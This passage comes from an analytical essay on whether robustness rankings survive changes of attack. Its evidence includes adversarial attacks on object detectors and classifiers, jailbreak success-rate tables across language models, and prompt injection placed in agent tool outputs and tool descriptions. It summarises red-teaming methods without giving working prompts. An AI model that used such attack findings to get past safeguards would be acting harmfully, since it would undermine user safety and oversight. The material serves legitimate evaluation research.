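Under transfer attacks, the average fall ranges from 4.4% to 11.1% depending on the victim, but only from 6.4% to 8.0% depending on the surrogate. Calculations from the published table show that differences between victims account for about 65% of the variation in the 42 transfer results, and differences between surrogates for another 6%. The remaining 29% is interaction between victim and surrogate plus measurement noise, which can't be separated because the table has one result per pair and no error bars.

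The order of the detectors is also fairly stable. Any two victims have five surrogates in common, and in 15 of the 21 pairs of victims, the same detector does worse under all five. Only one of the 21 pairs of surrogates keeps the same order across all the victims they share. The table therefore ranks detectors much more consistently than surrogates, although the survey classifies the fall in mAP as a measure of attack strength.

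But every column comes from the same algorithm with the same pixel limit, so changing the surrogate changes the attack only slightly, and one would expect the effect to be small. When Nguyen and colleagues ran eight different attacks on one detector, the falls ranged from 6% to 56%.

### White-box and transfer attacks

Model rankings differ between white-box and transfer attacks. The MobileNet version of YOLOv3 had the largest fall under white-box attacks (43.4%) and the smallest average fall under transfer attacks (4.4%). Across the seven detectors, the rank correlation between the two falls is about −0.2, calculated from the published figures. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not correlated. Seven detectors are too few to establish that, but the difference for the MobileNet version is too large to be plausible as noise.

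With the seven white-box results added to the 42 transfer results, interaction and noise account for about 84% of the variation. Nguyen and colleagues also report a mean over all seven surrogates, including the white-box one, which hides this variation. By that mean, the MobileNet detector is the third most fragile.

Some of the interaction may come from white-box attacks that were too weak. Images made on RetinaNet lowered DeTR's mAP by 8.8%, more than the 8.0% from the white-box attack on DeTR. An attacker with full access to DeTR could also have used the RetinaNet images, so the white-box attack wasn't the strongest available. DeTR's apparent robustness in that column is therefore doubtful, and a later attack cut its mAP by 97.7%. Supporters of the fixed-attack view would expect the interaction to shrink as attacks get stronger.

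The MobileNet result is different because an attacker without access to the detector is more limited than one with access, though a stronger transfer attack might do more damage. A detector can be a good choice when attackers lack access to it and a bad one when they have it. The results therefore support a ranking of these detectors under transferred EBAD attacks, but not a single ranking for both threat models.

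### Eleven jailbreaks and five language models

*Fair ASR* compares a more varied set of attacks. It tests 11 jailbreak methods on the same 200 HarmBench requests with the same judge, and allows each method at most 100 responses per request from the model under attack. Three of the methods use fixed templates and run out of them after five to eight responses. The table shows six of the 11 methods.

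| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 78.5% |

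Across all 11 attacks, differences between attacks account for about 55% of the variation, differences between models for 23%, and interaction and noise for the remaining 22%.

Part of the model ranking survives a change of attack. All 11 attacks succeeded less often on gpt-oss-120b than on gpt-oss-20b or either Llama model, but these are the only three of the ten model pairs that keep the same order under every attack. GPT-4o looks far more robust than gpt-oss-20b under Best-of-N and far less robust under PAIR. It has the lower attack success rate under six attacks and the higher one under five, so calling either model more robust in general would be misleading. Some of these reversals could come from the judge, whose error rate may differ between models and attacks.

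The ranking of attacks also depends on the number of responses allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a language model to search through a tree of prompts, leads Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five responses but trails it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100.

A second experiment used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, 20 responses per request and a different judge. It included ReCode, an attack that the paper introduces.

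| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most robust of the three models under TAP and the least robust under ReNeLLM. The differences are too large to be sampling error from using only 100 requests.

A supporter of the worst-case view can rank models even if the interaction is large, by comparing only the highest success rate that any attack reached on each model. Before ReCode, these maximums were 50% for GPT-5, 54% for Gemini and 43% for Claude. With ReCode and its variants, they are 85%, 80% and 57%. GPT-5 and Gemini swap places, although the gap between them is within sampling error both times. Ranking by the maximum avoids the averaging problem, but the rankings remain provisional because a new attack can raise one model's maximum more than another's.

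The shares of variation attributed to attacks and models depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. *CART* (2026), which has language models write and adapt test prompts, kept the model under attack the same. Changing the model that wrote the prompts accounted for 73.9% of the variation, and changing the judge for 5.6%. In *ACEA* (2026), an arena for automated attackers and defenders, changing the protected model made a large difference. Against the weakest defence, the same attacker never succeeded when the defence protected one model, but succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds when it protected another. Neither result shows whether attacks or models matter more in general.

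### The same text in a different place

Even a very small change of attack can upset a ranking. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), Sakib, Haque and colleagues tested prompt injection on 13 language models working as agents, which carried out tasks with software tools. They put identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in the description the model reads to learn what the tool does, and kept the tasks and the test for success the same.

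The average success rate was 37.5% for tool outputs and 31.5% for tool descriptions, so neither location was much more dangerous overall. But the averages for individual models differed greatly.

| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

When the text moved, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) swapped places. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so knowing which of two models better resists one version is little help in predicting which better resists the other. A few models account for many of the swaps. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (35%) swapped, by calculation from the published results.

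This interaction doesn't look like noise. Sakib and colleagues used three of their four sets of tasks to predict which location would be more dangerous for each model in the fourth, and were right in 76.9% of cases. Their statistical model also fitted much better when it included an interaction between model and location. The interaction between the model and the task the attacker wanted it to carry out accounted for even more of the variation.

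Ranking each model by the higher of its two rates gives an order that disagrees with the tool-output ranking on only 15 of the 78 pairs. A benchmark that tests only tool outputs would therefore predict this combined risk better than it predicts the risk from tool descriptions, though its result for Gemini 3 Flash would still be badly misleading.

### The same attack with a different system prompt

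The model's setup can change as well as the attack. Park, Kim and colleagues tested this in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). They used three attack methods to prepare jailbreak prompts against seven language models in their default state. They then sent the same jailbreak prompts to the same models with a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message) that gave the model a personality. The five system prompts were based on the "Big Five" personality traits, and none concerned safety. They set the models' temperature to zero, so random word choice can't explain the differences in the models' responses.

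One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt gave the model a conscientious personality. The same prompt raised another attack's rate by only 4 points and did not change the rate of the third. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of the AutoDAN attack fell from 54% to as low as 2%. No personality was consistently safer across models and attacks. Without a jailbreak, the success rate was zero under every system prompt.

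Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default. That is close to what we would expect if the default were one of six equally good settings for the attacker, since at least one of the other five would then beat it in five sixths of the combinations, or about 17.5 of 21. The count is still somewhat surprising, because the attacks were prepared against the default and one might expect them to work best there. The size of the changes is better evidence that the system prompt matters.

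The study suggests writing the success rate as a function of the model, the attack and the model's state. A comparison of two models under their default settings may not hold once companies add their own instructions, even if the attack is the same.

### Whether an attack can tell models apart

A stable ranking also requires attacks that affect models differently, a property Kaur calls discrimination. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models does not discriminate between them, so its failure against a model is not evidence that the model is safe.

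ReNeLLM comes close to this case in the *Fair ASR* table. It has the highest average success rate of the 11 attacks, 98.7%, but its rates on the five models differ by at most 2.5 points. Rainbow Teaming averages 65.9%, and its rates range from 0% to 98%.

Rainbow Teaming isn't necessarily the better test of worst-case robustness, because the ReNeLLM results may show that all five models are unsafe when an attacker gets 100 responses. To know whether an attack distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, researchers would need to try it on a model they already know is safe, and they rarely have such a language model.

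Measuring the attacker's effort can recover some of the lost information. ReNeLLM needed 7.1 responses per request on average against gpt-oss-120b, but between 2.5 and 3.8 against the other four models. This is similar to comparing image classifiers by the smallest perturbation that fools each one when every success rate is close to 100%.

### Rating models and attacks on one scale

Chess ratings predict a game's result from the difference between the two players' strengths. Several researchers have fitted similar models to attack results, usually using log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) instead of percentages.

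The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Suppose one attack succeeds on 10% of requests to model X and 20% to model Y, and a stronger attack succeeds on 50% and 69%. The gap grows from 10 points to 19, which is an interaction in percentages. But the odds for Y are about 2.25 times the odds for X under both attacks, so there is almost no interaction in log-odds. Changing the scale can remove uneven gaps like these, but not a reversal such as the one between Gemini and Claude.

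Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues used this approach in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They collected results for more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using four jailbreak methods. They removed the attacking models' safety training to keep them from refusing to take part. For each pair, they kept the highest success rate that any method reached on 50 HarmBench requests.

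Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, were better attackers and usually harder targets. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues modelled the log-odds of a successful attack as a linear function of the capability gap between attacker and target. If every target had the same slope, changing the attacker would shift all the targets' log-odds by the same amount, and every attacker would rank the targets in the same order. But they fitted each target separately, so the slopes can differ.

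Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability scores predicted. This makes capability a less reliable predictor of robustness, but it doesn't undermine the ranking of models, since a target can be unusually robust against every attacker. The four attack methods all imitate the way people try to persuade a model, so the results provide little evidence about whether the ranking would hold for other kinds of attack.

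Item response theory, a method from educational testing, does something similar with individual test questions. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues applied it to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). The probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's safety, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. Since a is positive, a model with a higher θ has a better chance on every prompt. The formula therefore assumes a single ranking of models. Prompts can stretch or shrink the gaps between models, but they can't reverse the expected order.

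On each benchmark, the rank correlation between θ and the ordinary safety score was at least 0.97. This shows that θ reproduces the ranking by average score, but not that the ranking holds for each prompt. The method can also separate models whose ordinary scores are nearly identical. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their values of θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The estimates for these models depend on the few prompts that any of them failed.

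Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested the assumption of a single ranking more directly in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). They estimated a separate θ for each model on each of eight benchmarks and checked whether one underlying factor could explain the results. Across the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They concluded that a single safety ability can't summarise the benchmarks.

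Much of this disagreement has little to do with attacks. One benchmark measures truthfulness, and another marks models down for refusing harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, agreed well, with a correlation of 0.89. AdvBench also consists of harmful requests, but it was grouped with a health benchmark instead. The scoring method may explain part of this split, because AdvBench and the health benchmark are scored by searching for set phrases, while HarmBench and SORRY-Bench use language models as judges. All eight benchmarks also consist of prompts rather than attack methods, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether rankings survive a change of questions, which is a milder test than changing the attack.

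## Task performance under attack

Researchers can rank models by their performance under attack instead of counting successful attacks. Performance under attack is the first of three measures that Nguyen and colleagues list under model robustness.

Researchers can measure task performance under attack without defining a successful attack. The result also describes how well the model still works for a user. A robust accuracy of 74% means that the classifier labels about three in four attacked images correctly, while a fooling rate of 21% doesn't show how many it labelled correctly before the attack.

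### Mean and worst case

A model has a separate score for each attack, so ranking models requires combining each model's scores. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking either the mean or the worst score. These can rank two models differently, as in this invented example.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Model Y | 45% | 44% | 40% | 43% | 40% |

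Model X leads by 7 points on the mean, but model Y leads by 20 points on the worst case. The mean is the expected score if all three attacks are equally likely, which is a strange assumption when the attacker can choose. Adding two near-copies of attack 3 would lower the means to 38% for X and about 42% for Y, putting Y ahead. The worst-case score would stay the same, but it depends on only one attack.

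The worst case can also be taken over whole attacks or separately for each image. Suppose a classifier gets 100 images right, two attacks each make it misclassify 30 of them, and it is fooled by both attacks on none. Accuracy is 70% under either attack, but only 40% if the attacker can pick the better attack for each image. AutoAttack uses the per-image worst case. This is harder to compute for mAP, which ranks the boxes from all images together, so the effect of attacking one image depends on the others.

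*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests typed decision models, which are language models that answer with a probability, an option or a level instead of free text. Its twelve attacks reword the input, add misleading arguments or commands, or change the answer options. The table gives the attacks' success rates against two of the models, so lower is better for the model. The second row is calculated from the published results.

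| Summary of the twelve attacks | jevhome-E | CLM |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of question and attack | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| Mean of the twelve rates | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| Strongest attack | 83.9% | 60.6% |
| Questions on which any attack succeeded | 79.7% | 78.9% |

The first two rows differ only in that the first gives more weight to attacks that apply to more questions. This reverses the order of the models, although both differences are well within the margins of error. The strongest attack separates the models clearly, but it adds wrong options that closely resemble the right one, and at most 67 questions were suitable for it. Because it was not used on most questions, its success rate on jevhome-E can be higher than the rate for all twelve attacks combined.

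### What the user still gets

mAP, the usual metric, doesn't always capture what matters to users. An attack that only slows a detector down may leave its mAP unchanged. Because mAP averages over all objects, it can also hide which ones the detector stops detecting. When Nguyen and colleagues tried transfer attacks on 26 detectors, the mAP of older models such as Faster R-CNN fell 10 to 20 percentage points more on small objects than on larger ones. A car's detector could therefore miss more distant pedestrians than its overall mAP suggests. But mAP can also overstate the harm, as *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* argues.

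How a service uses a model's answers also matters. Hu and colleagues considered a service that acts automatically on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Answers still handled automatically | Attacked requests that end in a wrong automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux Instant | 55.8% | 70.7% | 17.9% |
| Kev-4B | 50.9% | 51.0% | 2.5% |

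The last two columns cover only questions that the model answered correctly and confidently before the attack. StartLux is more accurate under attack, but a service using it would take about seven times as many wrong actions as one using Kev-4B. With Kev-4B, people would have to handle nearly half of the requests, but a bank approving transfers might well still prefer it.

Other safeguards around the model can also change the result. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) attacked an undefended classifier with AutoAttack and with DeepFool, which makes very small changes. Both attacks succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image tried, so accuracy under attack was zero with each. The researchers then added a simple detector that checks the classifier's internal signals for traces of tampering. Only 0.33% of AutoAttack's images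 got past it, compared with 47% of DeepFool's. They argue that AutoAttack at its usual pixel limit of 8/255 is unrealistically strong for a benchmark because its changes are easy to detect.

The experiment shows that a classifier's score under attack may not predict how a whole system performs, even when the attack stays the same. But I don't find it convincing as a case against strong attacks, because neither attack was designed to evade the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues broke another defence that included a detector by designing an attack to evade it.

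### A head start on clean images

Task performance under attack depends on the attack as much as a success rate does. For example, with the same pixel limit and number of steps, DeTR's mAP under the attack in *Corrupting Attention* was about a quarter of its mAP under an earlier attack, AFOG.

For classifiers, the score also gives the same information as the fooling rate once the clean accuracy is known. Lorenz and colleagues similarly describe their success rate as robust accuracy from the attacker's perspective.

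Ranking by this score also favors models that performed better before the attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on two detectors, using the victim as the only surrogate in each case. The table shows the results, with the absolute drops calculated from the mAP scores.

| | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 58.1 | 52.8 | Faster R-CNN |
| mAP after ten queries | 45.1 | 41.2 | Faster R-CNN |
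| Absolute drop, ten queries | 13.0 | 11.6 | YOLOv3 |
| Percentage drop, ten queries | 22.4% | 22.0% | YOLOv3 |
| mAP after one query | 44.0 | 39.2 | Faster R-CNN |
| Absolute drop, one query | 14.1 | 13.6 | YOLOv3 |
| Percentage drop, one query | 24.3% | 25.8% | Faster R-CNN |

After ten queries, Faster R-CNN has the higher remaining score, but YOLOv3 has lost a slightly smaller share of its clean score. If YOLOv3 had ended at 41.0 instead of 41.2, the percentages would have been nearly equal. There are no error bars, so the comparison only illustrates how the measures can disagree. With a single query, the order by percentage drop reverses, while the order by the other two measures stays the same.

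Faster R-CNN kept a higher mAP than YOLOv3 under all eight attacks that the survey ran on both detectors with ten queries. But YOLOv3's mAP fell by a smaller percentage under five of the attacks and by fewer points under six. Much of Faster R-CNN's lead under attack therefore seems to come from its 5.3-point lead on clean images.

### Absolute and percentage drops

The obvious remedy is to report how far the score fell. If a model scores c on clean inputs and a on attacked ones, then

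absolute drop = c − a

percentage drop = 100% × (c − a) / c.

Nguyen and colleagues use the percentage drop because versions of the same detector can have different clean scores. If a classifier's initial mistakes stay mistakes under attack, its percentage drop equals the fooling rate over the inputs it first got right, and its absolute drop equals the fooling rate with all inputs in the denominator. Anyone who reports performance under attack to avoid fooling rates, then takes a percentage to correct for clean performance, is therefore reporting a fooling rate again. This equivalence doesn't hold for detectors, because mAP isn't a simple count of right answers.

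Both kinds of drop can make a poor model look robust, because it has little performance to lose. Hu and colleagues report these results for two of their models.

| | jevhome-E | StartLux Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 48.5% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy under attack | 36.1% | 55.8% |
| Absolute drop | 12.4 points | 34.6 points |
| Percentage drop | 25.6% | 38.3% |

jevhome-E looks more robust by either drop, but StartLux still gives far more right answers under attack. In the extreme case, a model that ignores its input and always answers "yes" has no drop. Dividing the drop by the clean score narrows the gap between the two models, but it doesn't show that jevhome-E was wrong half the time before the attack. A more ambitious correction is to fit a baseline and compare each model with what its clean score would predict.

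A drop is also misleading if the clean and attacked scores come from different inputs. Hu and colleagues report a percentage drop of 42.1% for Jev, the main model in their study. This compares Jev's clean accuracy on all 862 questions with its accuracy on altered versions of only the questions it had passed in a preliminary check. When both scores cover the same questions, accuracy falls from 99.3% to 53.9%, a drop of 45.7%, which is close to the attack success rate of 46.3%. The figures for jevhome-E and StartLux have the same mismatch, so their drops are approximate.

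### The Resilience Gap

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, applies the absolute drop to language models. Maple and colleagues define its Resilience Gap as

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate under attack.

The average gap was 7.57 percentage points. A negative gap means that a system gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one.

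The 264 requests came from a public set of about 12,000. Maple and colleagues tried that set on 12 systems and kept requests that produced an unsafe response from at least two. Among these, they preferred requests that most systems had handled safely, so that the attacks would have safe behaviour to break. Two reviewers then chose 24 requests for each of 11 types of harm. The benchmark includes 12 jailbreaks, each delivered in a single message, but the results leave out one that the automated judges couldn't assess properly.

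The three smaller models tested, Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps. Qwen's gap may be too high because the researchers also used it to choose the most effective attack settings.

The results by type of request show how much the gap depends on the starting point. The table gives results for five of the 11 types, averaged over the eight systems. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

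| Type of request | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 10.7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 2.8 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.3 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.9 |

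Violent crimes have the largest gap of the 11 types, but eight of the other ten have a higher unsafe rate under attack. The gap for violent crimes is large mainly because the systems almost never gave unsafe responses to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues point out that types with a high initial unsafe rate have less room to get worse.

Another problem with relative changes is that they depend on whether one counts safe or unsafe responses. Safe responses fell by a larger proportion for non-violent crimes than for child sexual exploitation (12.7% against 10.1%), but the unsafe rate grew by a larger factor for child sexual exploitation. The absolute change is the same size either way. Large factors can also rest on very few responses. With 24 requests and eight systems, the initial rate for violent crimes corresponds to just 3 unsafe responses out of 192.

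In addition to measuring the gap, the benchmark grades each system by comparing its unsafe-response rate with that of a fixed reference system, once for plain requests and once under attack. The grades show when a system with a small gap was already unsafe on plain requests, but not when a system is safe only because it refuses everything. Maple and colleagues note that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" and therefore recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

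Judge error makes the gap harder to interpret. On 859 human-labeled responses, the automated judges marked 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the measured unsafe rate would then be at least 37.9% even for perfectly safe systems, and it was only 18.65% under attack. Correcting the results with these published rates would give a negative unsafe rate. A proper correction needs error rates measured on responses like those in the benchmark.

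Readers also cannot compare gaps across different sets of attacks. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, MLCommons, the organisation behind it, found that attacks reduced text models' safety scores by an average of 19.81%, and 35 of 39 models received lower grades. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap in version 1.0 as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and judges all changed. A negative gap also doesn't guarantee that a system will resist other attacks. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers bypassed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards with success rates of 98% to 100% in every area tested.

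## Effective robustness: performance beyond what clean performance predicts

Like a drop in score, effective robustness corrects for clean performance, but it does so by comparing a model's score under attack with what is typical for models with the same clean performance. Nguyen and colleagues list it second among their three measures of model robustness.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to study natural changes in data, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object, rather than attacks. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. They objected that researchers often credited a technique with improving robustness when it had only produced a more accurate model, which then scored better on every test set.

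### Fitting the baseline

The method starts with standard models, which have no special defence and saw only the usual ImageNet training images. Taori and colleagues had 78 of them. For each one, they plotted accuracy on the changed images against accuracy on the ordinary test set, and they fitted a line through the points. The height of the line at clean accuracy c is the baseline β(c), the accuracy on changed images to expect from an ordinary model. A model's effective robustness is

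ρ = accuracy on changed images − β(clean accuracy).

A positive ρ means that the model does better than its clean accuracy predicts.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitted

logit β(c) = a × logit(c) + b.

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, and on the logit scale this change is about 18 times as large as going from 50% to 51%. The scaling also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, but Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the best fit.

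Two models illustrate the need for a baseline. One model's accuracy falls from 0.80 on the original images to 0.75 on the changed images, and the other's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the changed images, but it lost far more accuracy. The original example has no baseline, so the table uses an invented one, with a = 0.89 and b = −0.57. The fooling rates assume that images misclassified before the change stay misclassified after it.

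| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on changed images | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Baseline β | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Effective robustness | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| Fooling rate | 6.25% | 15.6% |

The first model does better on both measures. The fooling rate already partly accounts for clean performance, so the baseline does not change the ranking for this pair.

For other pairs of models, fooling rate and effective robustness disagree. Two models on this baseline, with clean accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90, have fooling rates of 17.5% and 11.1%. The more accurate model therefore looks more robust by fooling rate, although both are as robust as their clean accuracy predicts. A model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.68 has an effective robustness of +0.02, and one whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.79 has −0.01, but the second has the lower fooling rate (12.2%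 against 15%).

Every correction for clean performance assumes some baseline. Comparing fooling rates treats two models as equally robust if they keep the same share of their correct answers, while comparing absolute drops does so if they lose the same number of points. Effective robustness instead estimates the baseline from data, which is an improvement only when the data follow a clear line.

### How well natural changes fit a line

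The line can fit closely on natural changes. For ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set, Taori and colleagues report an r² of 1.00, so clean accuracy explains nearly all the variation between standard models. The r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

Few models were far above these lines. On ImageNetV2, the main exceptions among accurate models were trained on much more data. A network trained on 11,000 image classes was 2.1 percentage points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it, but a network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it. *Models Out of Line* (2022) calls models that break the trend "exceedingly rare".

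Adversarially trained models did well on natural tests built from video frames. For each frame, Taori and colleagues looked at up to 20 similar neighbouring frames and counted a mistake if the classifier got any of them wrong. On the two video sets, the adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line. This makes sense because picking the worst of several similar frames is a mild form of attack. Most of these models were still less accurate on the frames than undefended versions of the same network, a loss that relative robustness would show.

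*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models and several other tasks. On three other collections of photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, the linear fit had an R² above 0.99. The fit failed in other cases. Models that were 95% accurate at detecting tumours in tissue from hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50% to 95% on tissue from a new hospital. The slope can also be negative, as *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) showed. A baseline therefore needs to be checked for each new test, even when there is no attacker.

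### Why an attacker can break the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why the lines appear. Points from two classes scatter around opposite centres in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier scores each point by how far it lies along one direction. In the new data, the centres have moved a fixed distance in some other direction. Their set-up leads to

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = k × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + m × cos θ,

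where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a scaling similar to the logit, and θ is the angle between the movement and the classifier's direction. The constants k and m depend on the change in the data and are the same for every classifier.

If the centres move in a random direction, cos θ is tiny, typically around 0.003 in 100,000 dimensions. The last term is then close to zero, so all the classifiers fall on one line, whatever method produced them.

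An attacker who knows the models can aim the direction at one classifier instead of picking it at random. This makes cos θ close to −1 for that classifier and others like it, but barely affects the rest, so clean accuracy no longer determines accuracy on the new data. Transfer attacks work similarly, in that the damage depends on how closely the victim resembles the surrogate.

A white-box attack uses a different direction for each model. In the simplified setting, cos θ would be −1 for every classifier, and the formula would again give a straight line, but a lower one. This result relies on all linear classifiers being equally sensitive to movement along their own direction. Deep networks vary in their sensitivity to small changes, which depends heavily on training. Miller and colleagues point out that models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in accuracy under attack.

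Taori and colleagues found a related effect with ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. One line couldn't fit both groups, so Taori and colleagues fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. A transfer attack could similarly change the slope of the baseline at its surrogate's clean accuracy.

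### The first results under attack

Nguyen and colleagues write that effective robustness "can be readily adapted" to attacks, but they don't try it in their experiments. β has to be the expected performance on attacked images, given the clean score, but they describe it loosely as baseline performance on clean images.

Taori and colleagues had already applied the measure to attacks. Their 213 conditions included four versions of projected gradient descent, each with 100 steps. Two limited the largest change in any pixel, to 0.5/255 and 2/255, and two limited the overall size of the change. To save computation, they attacked most models on only a tenth of the images. They fitted a baseline to the standard models, as before, and several defended models scored well above it.

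But the baseline predicted accuracy under attack poorly. Taori and colleagues publish each model's clean accuracy and its average accuracy under the four attacks. A calculation from these figures, without logit scaling, shows that clean accuracy explains only about 40% of the variation in accuracy under attack among some 70 standard models. Among three undefended networks with clean accuracies near 76%, average accuracy under attack was 17.7% for DPN-68, 21.2% for ResNet-50 and 31.1% for EfficientNet-B0.

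The table uses a straight line fitted to the same figures. The first four networks are standard models, and the last is adversarially trained.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Predicted | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1% | 35.2% | 29.3% | +5.9 |
| FixResNet50 | 79.0% | 15.3% | 26.6% | −11.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 21.2% | 24.6% | −3.4 |
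| AlexNet | 56.5% | 24.1% | 11.6% | +12.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 57.9% | 56.3% | 12.5% | +43.8 |

The adversarially trained network is too far above the line for scatter to explain its advantage. But AlexNet, which has no defence, also appears 12.5 points more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. On ImageNetV2, where the line fits well, AlexNet was within 0.3 points of the baseline. An effective robustness of 5 or 10 points under these attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

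Whether the line slopes up or down isn't settled either. In these data, more accurate networks tend to do better under attack, but Su and colleagues found that smaller alterations were enough to fool more accurate networks. The two studies measured different things. An average over weak attacks still reflects clean accuracy, while the smallest successful alteration is measured only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack. A baseline fitted to one kind of result therefore can't be used for the other.

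Taori and colleagues also tested whether effective robustness under attack predicts effective robustness to natural changes. Among non-standard models, the correlation was −0.05 for ImageNetV2. For the worst of several neighbouring video frames, it was 0.84 on one video set and 0.70 on the other. A model can be far above the line on one kind of test and close to it on another, so effective robustness has to be reported together with the test used to measure it.

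### When every undefended model scores zero

A stronger attack makes the problem worse. Half a step of pixel brightness is a very small limit, and an average of 21% may include an accuracy close to zero under the harsher attacks. The undefended network on RobustBench also has an accuracy close to zero.

If all standard models score zero under an attack, the baseline is zero at every level of clean accuracy. Then

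ρ = performance under attack − 0,

and effective robustness is just performance under attack by another name. It makes no allowance for clean performance, which was its whole purpose. The logit scale fails as well, since the logit of zero is minus infinity.

Researchers could weaken the attack until the undefended models score above zero, but the results would then be less informative about the worst case. They could also fit the line to defended models only, which gives a usable spread of scores but tests whether a defence helps more than other defences rather than whether it helps at all.

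### The reference models decide the answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide data for the second option in *OODRobustBench*. They evaluated 706 defended image classifiers, 187 from RobustBench or other published work and the rest their own. Most had been adversarially trained.

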